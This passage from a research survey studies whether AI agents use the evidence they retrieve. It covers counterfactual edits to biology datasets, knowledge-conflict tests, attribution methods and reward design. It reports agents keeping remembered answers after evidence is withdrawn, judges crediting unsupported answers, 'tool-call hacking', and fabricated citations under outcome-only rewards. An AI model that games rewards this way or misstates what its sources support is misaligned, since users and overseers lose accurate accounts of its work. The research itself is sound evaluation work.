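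- The reversed version supports a different option. Here, it swaps the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, in every cell, so that PAX7 now looks like the marker.

They recalculated the statistic on every file and accepted only the versions that gave the intended result, which they call verified counterfactuals.

An edit can also leave traces in a file. During development, one agent discovered a swap because the header of a compressed file still contained an old file name. The original files also contained precomputed summaries that would still have shown the unedited evidence after an edit. Zhang and Li therefore passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such traces. If they had cleaned only the edited files, the cleaning could have revealed which files had been edited.

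### Scoring an answer across the versions

The same agent works on each version in a fresh workspace, with the same prompt. It gives an answer, a confidence, and a judgement of whether the data support the answer. Let $E$ be the original data, $T_B E$ the withdrawal version and $T_C E$ the reversed version. If $a$ is the agent's answer, $c^\star$ the benchmark's answer and $c'$ the answer that the reversed data support, then evidence-grounded accuracy is

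$$\mathrm{EGA} = \Pr\big[a(E)=c^\star \,\wedge\, \big(a(T_B E)\neq a(E) \vee \mathrm{flag}(T_B E)\big) \,\wedge\, a(T_C E)=c'\big],$$

where "flag" means that the agent states that the data do not support an answer. A correct answer counts only if the agent also passes the withdrawal and reversal tests. A strict variant accepts only a warning after the withdrawal. An agent that picked one of four options at random each time, and never gave a warning, would score under 5%.

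Zhang and Li also sort correct answers by how the agent responded to the two edits. The last column of the table counts the 16 runs on the PECAM1 question, all of which were correct on the original data.

| Route | After withdrawal | After reversal | PECAM1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes or warns | Follows the data | 3 |
| Eliminated | Keeps the answer | Follows the data | 2 |
| Responds to removal only | Changes or warns | Keeps the answer | 0 |
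| Recalled | Keeps the answer | Keeps the answer | 11 |
| Other | Either | Picks a third option or none | 0 |

Accuracy on this question is 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16 (19%). The three derived runs all came from Claude Haiku 4.5. They still chose PECAM1 after its deletion, but they passed because they warned that the question could not be answered from the data.

Zhang and Li acknowledge that the names of the routes are interpretations. The table would also classify an answer as recalled if the agent used the original data and relied on memory only after the reversal.

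### What the agents did

Zhang and Li tested three Claude models in Claude Code, two GPT-5.6 models in Codex CLI, and Claude Sonnet 5 in Biomni, an agent built for biology. They ran each question once with Biomni and three times with the others. The table shows the results on the 18 questions, in percent. "Credit after withdrawal" is the score agents still receive under the benchmark's original answers after the evidence for those answers is gone.

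| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed the reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | not tested | 72 | 67 | 39 |

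On average, the three agents in Claude Code answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any. After the withdrawal they still earned 77% of the credit. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

Random variation explains little of this, because the agents gave the same answer in 98% of comparisons between the original and null versions, the same rate as when they ran twice on the original data. In 35% of the runs where the evidence had been withdrawn, they reported that the question could not be answered from the data, but in 84% of these cases they gave the benchmark's answer anyway. The questions offered no way to decline, so an agent that had correctly found the evidence missing still had to pick an answer.

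The most accurate agents tended to have the lowest evidence-grounded accuracy, but with only six agents, this could be due to chance. Haiku leads partly because it changed its answer after a withdrawal without a warning, which may have been a guess. Under the strict variant, all the agents scored between 17% and 28%.

### Hiding the gene names

The agents might have failed to follow reversed data because they couldn't do the analysis. To check, Zhang and Li took ten questions that name genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the text. The evidence was unchanged, but knowledge of particular genes no longer helped. The table gives average percentages for the three models in Claude Code.

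| | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87 | 27 |
| Accuracy with data | 94 | 91 |
| Followed the reversal | 58 | 93 |
| Credit after withdrawal | 79 | 52 |
| EGA | 39 | 69 |

Once the names were removed, the agents followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, so they could evidently do the analysis. The two GPT models changed in the same way. The models could still answer one question without data because they recognised the study from its background description, but excluding that question made little difference to the share of reversals the Claude agents followed.

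This is strong evidence that knowledge of the genes made agents less likely to follow the data, but it doesn't show whether they were wrong to resist. Replacing the gene names with codes would prevent an agent from carelessly recalling an answer, but it would also remove the biological expectations that could give it good reason to doubt the data.

The experiment also shows that evidence-grounded accuracy can miss some uses of evidence. With the names hidden, accuracy was still 22 points higher than evidence-grounded accuracy, although the agents could remember very little. Their explanations show that after a deletion they often chose the missing gene because none of the other three fitted the data. This elimination still relies on the data, so the 41% on the main questions probably understates how often the agents used evidence. The agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs,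 which may be a fairer figure.

### Problems with little to remember

Another four problems came from GeneBench-Pro, a statistical genetics benchmark that uses synthetic data. An agent passes only if every quantity it reports is close enough to the true value. Opus passed 42% of the time, Sonnet 17% and Haiku never.

With accuracy this low, comparing agents' answers with the right ones cannot show whether the agents respond to an edit. Zhang and Li instead checked whether an agent's answer changed as the truth did. In one problem, swapping the case and control samples changes the true difference between them from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus estimated 1.87 before the swap and −1.87 after it. The benchmark scored both estimates zero, even though the swap had reversed Opus's estimate exactly.

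The Claude models' answers changed consistently in 53% of comparisons, about as often as two runs on unchanged data agreed (47%), so their remaining failures may be mostly due to unstable analysis. However, they handled some withdrawals badly. When the researchers shuffled the genetic data among donors, the agents fitted a model and reported a near-zero effect but never warned that the signal was gone.

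### Graders that reward the old answer

Zhang and Li used the same runs to test the graders. For pairs of runs on reversed data, one that followed the reversal and one that did not, they calculated how often a grader scored the first higher, counting ties as half. A grader that rewards evidence use should get close to 1. On a common set of runs, the benchmark's own scoring got 0.11. This low result is nearly automatic, because the benchmark marks every run against the answer from before the reversal.

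Judging models did no better, even though they saw a condensed log of each agent's analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.10. It was understandable that they marked the new answer as wrong, because they had not been told about the edits and had the old answer as a reference. But the logs contained signs of a problem. After the deletion of the gene TMPRSS2, Sonnet wrote that its answer was a "low-confidence extrapolation" that drew on prior knowledge, and the Opus judge still gave the run 6 out of 10.

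The researchers then told the judges that matching the reference was not enough and that answers without support in the agent's own analysis must score low. The two scores rose to 0.83 and 0.73, and the TMPRSS2 run's score fell to 2 out of 10. No human graders checked the judges' verdicts. Even with the new instruction, the judges gave some credit to answers whose evidence was gone.

Another remedy was to add an answer option stating that the data were insufficient. The agents never chose this option when the data were intact, but chose it in 57% of runs after a withdrawal, which cut the credit for the old answer from 77% to 31%. The option helped little with reversed data, where the evidence does support an answer. Zhang and Li recommend that benchmarks offer this option, supply a verified withdrawal and reversal with every question, and report how accurate agents are when given no data.

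### How much the results can bear

Eighteen questions is a small sample, and repeating each one three times doesn't make it larger. For Sonnet, the 95% interval for the share of reversals followed runs from 30% to 74%. A few questions also have a large effect on the results. The agents never followed the reversal on two of the eighteen questions. One of those two and one other question allow a second reasonable analysis. Excluding both questions that allow a second analysis raises the Claude agents' average from 61% to 65%.

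The questions are also atypical, because each had to be answerable with a single calculation. Six ask about marker genes, many of which are textbook knowledge, and the Claude agents answered those six correctly 96% of the time without data. Agents may rely more on the data when a question is about something new.

Some refusals to follow reversed data look sensible. In one run, Sonnet found that RHO, a gene associated with the eye's rod cells, was far more active in cone cells. It concluded that the column looked "mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. A biologist might well suspect the same, and a user would learn of the problem from the explanation. But Zhang and Li point out that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed unremarkable reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). However, only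 13% of the runs that kept the old answer claimed full support from the data, so most gave readers at least some sign that the evidence was weak.

### From data files to documents

The paired versions, null edits, scoring and hidden names would all work for documents, but the reference statistic would not. Software can calculate which gene is most active, but someone has to read a set of documents to determine which answer they support. A search agent may also never open the edited page, or may find the original fact elsewhere. The figures of 41% and 61% are therefore weak evidence about search agents.

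Meng and colleagues applied similar edits to the text evidence of an agent they had trained. It responded correctly to 92.2% of paraphrases, which should leave the answer unchanged, and to 69.4% of edits that changed the meaning. When they deleted the statement of a museum founder's birthplace, the agent, which had previously named the city, replied that the evidence did not give it. Some failures had little to do with ignoring evidence. For example, when a text stated that not all six sensors had passed a test, the agent concluded that some had passed, which doesn't follow.

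The largest of these document experiments is in *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026). It uses 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages, one supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer, and one leaving the question open. About half the questions concern events from before the models' training data ended, and the rest concern later events. The table gives results in percent for the five models that answered both sets. All five are older than most of the models Zhang and Li tested.

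| Model | Earlier events: right with true passage | Earlier events: adopted false answer | Later events: right with true passage | Later events: adopted false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3 | 42.7 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| o4-mini | 85.8 | 33.9 | 86.2 | 80.5 |

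These figures imply that GPT-5.1's answers followed both passages on 79 to 87% of the questions about later events, but on only 35 to 43% of the questions about earlier events. Its accuracy on earlier events was high when the passages were true, so that accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Memory is the likely cause, because within the earlier events GPT-5.1 adopted 33% of the false answers when it knew the true one and 76% when it didn't.

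Giving the model an open-ended passage is similar to withdrawing the evidence. With these passages, GPT-5.1 declined to answer 60% of the time for later events and 5% of the time for earlier ones. The instructions allowed it to use its own knowledge, so answering about earlier events was acceptable. Without a passage, it got under 5% right for later events, so most of the answers it did give about them were probably wrong.

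### How instructions change the result

In this first test, Lai and Huang told the models to give the answer they believed correct if a passage contradicted their knowledge, so a model that rejected a false passage was following instructions. Lai and Huang then told the models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. Under the second instructions, GPT-5.1 adopted false answers about earlier events 74.8% of the time, up from 42.7%, and o4-mini did so 87.0% of the time, up from 33.9%.

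GPT-5.1 had switched from the true answer to the false one on 552 questions. When the researchers instead warned it that passages might be misleading and told it to trust its own knowledge, it gave the true answer on 546 of them. The model's memory and the passages were the same both times, so whether it followed its memory or the passage depended largely on the instructions. A test of a product therefore needs to use the product's own instructions.

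The passages are less reliable than the edited data files. Software checked that each contained or lacked certain words, but the paper reports no human check that the passages supported the intended answers. When instructed to verify, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer but declined to answer from the true passage on 186 of the 958 questions it had previously answered correctly with both passages. The false passages may have stated their answers more plainly, so a human check would have been useful.

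Differences in the quality of passages may also explain why older experiments disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages and found that models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed fluent contradictory passages 96% of the time. A crude swap can leave a passage that doesn't quite make sense, which gives a model some reason to ignore it.

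### When the documents are right and memory is wrong

Questions that a model answers wrongly from memory allow a reversal test without false documents, because a correct passage contradicts the model's answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* collected questions that four open models had answered wrongly from memory, then supplied passages containing the right answer, with or without the model's earlier error stated in the conversation. The accuracy of one model, Nemotron, fell by 16.1 points when a confident statement of the error came first, and by 32.9 points when the user insisted that the error was correct.

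In a smaller experiment, Nemotron and another model, Qwen3.5, ran their own searches. Placing the page with the answer at the top of the first results often didn't help because the agents didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into their input raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. With only 25 or 26 questions, the sizes of these gains are uncertain, but an agent can clearly fail to follow a document because it never reads it. *BlindToChange* (2026) notes that most knowledge-conflict experiments give the model the new information, whereas a search agent must first suspect that its memory is out of date and then look for the change.

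Agents can also rely too heavily on a document. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 linked articles, and removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without the articles. It then added one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several true articles contradicted the false one and the agent could keep searching. *DRNoise* (2026) also found large losses when a single document stated a false answer directly and two indirect routes led to the true one.

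An agent that adopts whatever it reads would do well on a simple reversal but badly on this test, because the right response depends on the balance of the evidence. If a tester changes one page out of ten, a good agent should usually keep its answer, so a proper reversal has to change what the sources support as a whole.

### What reversals on the open web would require

Testers cannot edit the live web for an experiment, and publishing false pages would mislead real readers. As with replays, they would need a saved collection of pages with its own search engine, or software that alters pages before the agent receives them.

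The available evidence must also settle the answer to the question. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks "evidence-identifiable". Opinion and forecasting questions mostly don't meet this condition. It would also help to choose facts that could plausibly have been different, such as a company's leave allowance, so that an agent has little reason to suspect an error.

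For each question, the tester could then proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model the question without documents, several times, to learn whether it remembers the answer. The makers of *FIDES* (2026) do this for edited passages, and a lack of prior knowledge was their most common reason for rejecting one (38% of rejections).
2. Find every page that states or implies the answer, and change them all consistently, including dates, totals and search previews.
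3. Make a null version with harmless rewording and a withdrawal version without the answer, and pass all versions, including the original, through the same software.
4. Have people who don't know the original answer read the altered pages and report what they support. Their agreement would take the place of the reference statistic.
5. Run the agent several times on each version, under a rule fixed in advance for warnings and refusals.

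Inventing the names too would be the equivalent of coding the genes. *SynthWorlds* shows that software can do this across a linked collection of more than 6,000 documents. The software changes Geoffrey Hinton to Caleb Ardent everywhere, and if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

The work would take a lot of time. Tighidet and colleagues estimate that they spent about 200 hours annotating 100 short texts. At that rate, a question that depends on 20 web pages would take 40 hours, though pages on the same subject would share some of the work. Zhang and Li needed 2,944 runs for 22 questions, including follow-up experiments. Most of those runs lasted less than a minute, but a deep-research agent can take far longer to produce a single report.

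Some copies of the original fact would probably survive in translations, archived pages or link text. The tester can check whether an agent came across one by searching its trajectory for the old answer. Discarding those runs would bias the result, however, because the agents that search most thoroughly are the most likely to find a surviving copy. It would be better to correct the surviving copies in the collection and rerun every version.

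## Looking for evidence use inside the model

If a model remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany, deleting a page that states this fact will not change its answer. But its internal computation may still differ depending on whether it reads the fact or recalls it.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates that list in a series of layers. If $x^l$ is a token's hidden state after layer $l$, then

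$$x^l = x^{l-1} + a^l + m^l.$$

The term $a^l$ comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The term $m^l$ comes from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

Attention heads can copy "Berlin" from the document, but they also work with feed-forward blocks to recall it from the weights. According to earlier research summarised in *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), feed-forward blocks attach stored facts to a subject such as "Germany", and attention heads then carry those facts to the end of the text.

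### Tracing each word back to the documents

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced MIRAGE, which attributes individual tokens of an answer to tokens in the documents. It works as follows:

1. For each token in the finished answer, calculate the model's probabilities for the next token with the documents ($P_{\text{ctx}}$) and without them ($P_{\text{no-ctx}}$). The words already written stay in place both times.
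2. Measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_t P_{\text{ctx}}(t) \ln \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(t)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(t)}$, where $t$ runs over all possible tokens.
3. Flag the answer tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer.
4. For each flagged token, find the token the model would have written without the documents. Then calculate the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' probabilities, which measures how much a tiny change to each document token would alter that difference.
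5. Keep the document tokens with the largest gradients, such as the top 5%, and cite the documents that contain them.

Suppose a model gives "28" a probability of 0.90 with a company's leave policy in its context and 0.05 without it. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 2.4$. If the model would have written "25" without the policy, in step 4 we look for the document tokens that raise the probability of "28" relative to "25".

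Now suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with or without the documents. The divergence is then about 0, so MIRAGE will probably not flag the word. Even if MIRAGE did flag it, step 4 would not help, because the model's alternative is also "Berlin" and the difference between the two probabilities is always 0. MIRAGE uses information from inside the model, but it still starts by comparing predictions with and without the documents. It can therefore miss evidence use when the answer is overdetermined, just as deleting the documents can.

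Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgements on 1,144 examples in five languages, using answers from a small multilingual model. MIRAGE agreed with people 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after calibration on labelled examples. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters agreed with them 84.2% of the time after machine translation of all the text into English. But the human judges assessed whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it, so this agreement does not establish that MIRAGE's citations are faithful.

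In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, the open model Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. It cited a document which explains that the code stops the siren after an alarm has gone off. The entailment classifier accepted the citation, while MIRAGE attributed the sentence to no document. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim. But the model may have taken the keypad code from that document and misstated its purpose, in which case the document did influence the sentence.

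### Components that copy and components that recall

Another approach is to identify the parts of a model that copy from its input and the parts that supply stored facts. Ortu and colleagues used prompts that put the two in conflict, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, favoured the copied word in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

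They then converted each component's output into scores for the two words. The attention heads contributed more to the outcome than the feed-forward blocks. The most active heads all attended to "Google", and those that favoured "Apple" worked mainly by lowering the score of "Google". Strong attention to a passage therefore doesn't show that the model is copying from it, since the head may be lowering the scores of the words it attends to.

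Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. Without the false statement, GPT-2's first choice was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original study was supposed to include only facts that the model knew. After filtering the prompts again, they reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, however, the heads were much less specialised. One head contributed heavily to the copied word, but support for the true word was spread over many. Rewording the second sentence as a question also weakened copying, and changing the selected heads in GPT-2 had little effect for subjects that were rare in the original prompts. A list of copying heads made for one model and one kind of prompt may therefore be of little use for others.

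Which heads researchers find also depends on how they score them. They commonly score a "retrieval head" by the share of an answer's tokens for which it attends most strongly to the same token in the relevant passage. If the answer has four tokens and a head does this for three, it scores 0.75. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) adds that studies of fixed circuits do not fully explain how attention shifts from one generated token to the next.

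Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, turned the distinction between copying and recall into a detector for answers that retrieved documents contradict or don't support. It uses two scores:

- The context score, $E$, takes the 10% of document tokens that a head attends to most and measures how similar their average hidden state is to that of the answer token.
- The knowledge score, $P$, measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

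The detector adds up the knowledge scores of selected feed-forward blocks and subtracts the context scores of selected copying heads:

$$H = \alpha \sum P - \beta \sum E,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. A high $H$ suggests that the answer departs from the documents. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had higher context scores on truthful answers than on unsupported ones. Adding noise to the attention of copying heads, or amplifying the selected feed-forward blocks, also disrupted truthful answers more than doing the same to other components. This is some evidence that the components matter and do not just correlate with errors.

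As a detector, ReDeEP was only modestly better than existing methods. On RAGTruth, its better version had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82 across three Llama models, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for the best competing method on each. (The AUC is the probability that a random unsupported answer gets a higher score than a random truthful one, so 0.5 is chance.)

These figures measure how well the method detects errors, not how well it detects recall from memory. A correct answer from memory counts as truthful in this test if it agrees with the document. Its context score may also be high, because the document's words resemble the answer whichever source the model used. The knowledge score can also rise without any recall, because a feed-forward block can change the probabilities while processing something the model has just read.

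In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) added vectors to models' hidden states to push the models from recall to copying or back. This worked on three architectures and two question-answering benchmarks, but inducing copying was easier than restoring recall. The results show that internal changes can alter which source a model uses, but they do not show which source it was using before the intervention.

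### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests a model component by replacing its output in one run with its output from another. Van Dort and Heuss used it to study what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a source. In their example, the model must name the capital of Uganda. One run includes a document with the answer, Kampala, and the other includes an irrelevant document.

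After "Kampala", the model can either open a citation bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Let $D$ be the score of the bracket minus the score of the full stop. The effect of a swap is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}.$$

For example, suppose $D$ is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. The tester reruns the model on the irrelevant document but replaces one component's output with the output that component produced for the relevant document. If $D$ rises to 1, the effect is $(1+2)/(4+2) = 0.5$, so this component restores half the difference.

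Van Dort and Heuss found that the word "Uganda" in the question was especially important to the citation. The question is identical in both runs, but the activations at that word differ because the relevant document also mentions Uganda. Swapping these activations between the runs could restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a match between names in the document and the question.

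Many components contribute to this choice. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30%. On simple questions, amplifying a set of important components by 20% made the model add over 90% of the citations it had previously missed. The same change barely helped on 6,808 harder questions from HotpotQA, where it raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

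The activations at the answer word were not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may choose its citations through a process parallel to the one that produces the answer. But they measured only the choice to cite and did not trace how the model produced "Kampala", so the model might have read the name from the document or remembered it.

A tester could measure how far the model's score for "Kampala" exceeds its score for another city. Suppose the lead is 10 points, and falls to 6 when the tester replaces the outputs of the copying heads with those from the run with irrelevant text. This would suggest that copying had added 4 points to the lead. A test that looked only at the answer would miss this effect, because the model would still answer "Kampala".

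Other components can compensate for the swap, just as one document can stand in for another. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that replacing only the last token's hidden state barely affected the signal they were studying. They attribute this to later layers recovering the lost information from other positions. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a component was inactive.

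### Tests with known training data

Researchers can check whether a method separates reading from recall only if they know what the model has learned. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on one collection of cybersecurity documents and withheld another. For each of 1,987 questions, they combined three passages from the training collection with three from the withheld one. They then tested whether four attribution methods could distinguish the two kinds of passage.

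None of the four methods could do this. The best, TokenShapley, scored 52%, where guessing would give 50%. It uses the model's hidden states, while ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM rely on how the answer's probability changes when text is missing.

The test was hard because it used only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages, so removing a passage from either collection might have little effect. Trinh and colleagues also had to add rules to convert the methods' contribution scores into labels for memory and context. Even their ground truth records only whether the model had trained on a passage. A model can still read a passage it has seen before, and the label would not show this.

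Attribution methods also rank the same passages differently before and after training, with agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a fault, since the passages support the answer just as well as before. But if the aim is to measure use, some change may be right, because a model that has learned a fact may rely less on the passage that states it.

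The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. TracLLM usually did best at finding passages that helped a model answer correctly, but its rankings were among the least stable. ContextCite best predicted how removing text would change an answer's probability, which is close to what it is built to do. An auditor who picked a different method or measure could reach a different verdict on the same citation.

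Yu and colleagues got better results on an easier question, whether a model had seen a given Wikipedia passage in training. They compared the model's hidden states with and without the passage in the input, and trained a classifier to predict the answer. The classifier's AUC was 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, while measures based only on the probability of the text reached at most 0.60.

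Yu and colleagues inferred what the models had seen from dates, treating passages from before March 2017 as seen and passages from after February 2018 as unseen. This is questionable for recent models. The prompt that van Dort and Heuss used gives December 2023 as Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff, so that model may have seen many of the later passages. The classifier could partly have learned to distinguish older text from newer. Its performance also fell sharply on another benchmark, which Yu and colleagues attribute to differences in subject matter.

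Even a perfect classifier would show only that the hidden states contain information about familiarity, not that the model used its memory to write the answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot certify the source of an individual output. When they added noise to groups of layers, the classifier became less accurate. That helps locate the information, but it doesn't show that it affected what the model wrote.

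### From short answers to long searches

Most of these experiments use supplied passages and answers of a few words or sentences. A search agent may instead take its final answer directly from its own earlier reasoning. If the agent that read Britney Spears's biography had written "She was born in McComb" in its reasoning before answering "McComb", MIRAGE would keep that sentence when it removed the documents. The model could then copy "McComb" from its reasoning, and the final answer would seem not to depend on the biography.

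A tester would need to trace the answer to the notes and then the notes to the biography. The tester would also need to trace the agent's search queries. Attribution can go wrong at each added step.

Long searches also take more computation to analyse. MIRAGE runs the model over the text twice, then calculates gradients separately for each flagged token. A report with 300 flagged tokens would need 300 such calculations, each over an input that might contain dozens of web pages. Qi and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters and expect the computation to increase significantly with larger models and longer inputs.

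### Access for outside auditors

These methods require access that users of a commercial product usually lack. Patching requires reading and replacing activations, and computing gradients requires the weights. Qi and colleagues call open weights a "strict but necessary requirement" for MIRAGE. They could not use one existing set of human-labelled answers because the answers were generated by PaLM, a closed Google model.

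An auditor could feed a closed model's answer into an open model and analyse the open model instead. Qi and colleagues suggest studying a similar shortcut to reduce the computation needed to analyse large models, but they warn that forcing a model to reproduce an answer it would not naturally give may make the attribution invalid. The open model may not have learned the same facts, so it may use a document where the closed model relied on its training. The analysis would then misrepresent how the closed model produced its answer.

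MIRAGE's comparison of token probabilities requires less access to the model than its gradient calculations do. A provider could keep the weights private and still let auditors supply documents and receive token probabilities with and without them. This would identify words that depend on the documents, but it would not distinguish reading from recall when both produce the same word. To make that distinction, an auditor would have to work inside the provider's systems or rely on the provider to run the experiments and report the results accurately.

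## Training agents to use what they retrieve

Developers can test whether an agent uses its sources, and they can also reward it for doing so during training. But training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, so a reward meant to encourage evidence use may encourage behaviour that only resembles it.

### Why a reward for answers ignores evidence

Most of the agents in this section learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts each question several times, and training compares every attempt with the others in its group:

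$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely.

Suppose an agent attempts the question about the perfume Curious eight times under an exact-match reward. Four attempts take "McComb" from the biography, two recall it from training, and two answer "Houston". All six correct attempts get an $A_i$ of 0.58, so training reinforces recall as strongly as reading. If all eight attempts are correct, each gets 0, so training favours neither reading nor recall.

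In *Proof-of-Use* (October 2025), Ma and colleagues call the resulting failure tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns high rewards for correct answers and well-formed tool calls while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. One sign is that the agent relies on a single tool or a fixed pattern of calls. Another is that its reasoning or answers stay the same when the tools' results change meaningfully.

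DeepResearcher is an agent that learns from rewards for answers and format. When it was retrained with extra tools, web searches made up 94.6% of its calls, while only 3.2% opened a page. Heavy use of one tool doesn't by itself mean that an agent ignores evidence, because it could still read everything the tool returns. But these searches returned only titles, addresses and short snippets, so the agent had little evidence to use.

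### Higher accuracy with less support

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured how an outcome-only reward affects citations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical exam questions after searching clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and biomedical abstracts. Before answering, the agent writes an evidence summary in which every claim should cite a search result.

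The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 38,000 example runs from larger models, keeping only runs with correct answers and well-supported claims. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding either correct answers alone or a combination that includes support for the claims. Results in the table are percentages, except coverage, which is a score out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication | Coverage |
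|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| Examples, then outcome-only reward | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| Examples, then reward for support too | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |

Accuracy is the average over four benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored the other two measures on 800 questions. Coverage compares the agent's claims with the claims physicians thought a good summary should contain.

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by five points but nearly doubled fabrication. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its fabrication rate rose from 15.2% to 30.5% under the outcome-only reward and fell to 4.3% under the other reward.

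Chen and colleagues count a claim as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its cited results supports it, and they report one combined rate. In their main example, the problem is missing citations. Two agents correctly recommend metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes who has had a heart attack. The outcome-only agent searched once and made three claims, only one of which had a citation. One of the two uncited claims was that such drugs had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The true figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The agent that was also trained with the reward for support searched three times, found the trial report and cited a result for each of its three claims.

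### The gated reward

The reward that cut fabrication gives no credit for a correct answer unless every claim has support:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}.$$

- $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{faith}}$ comes from an entailment classifier, which estimates the probability that a claim's cited results support it. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average. If any claim scores lower or has no citation, it is −0.5.
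- $\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0]$ is the gate. It is 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return something relevant to the query.
- $r_{\text{concise}}$ is $-T/8$ for $T$ searches, down to a minimum of −1. It discourages an agent from collecting many results and citing several for each claim in the hope that one fits.

The table scores the two diabetes runs, assuming that every search returned relevant results and that the fully cited claims averaged 0.9.

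| Term | One search, one claim cited | Three searches, all claims cited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the gate | 0 | 1 |
| Relevant searches | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Support | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| Number of searches | −0.0125 | −0.0375 |
| Total | −0.0625 | 1.6125 |

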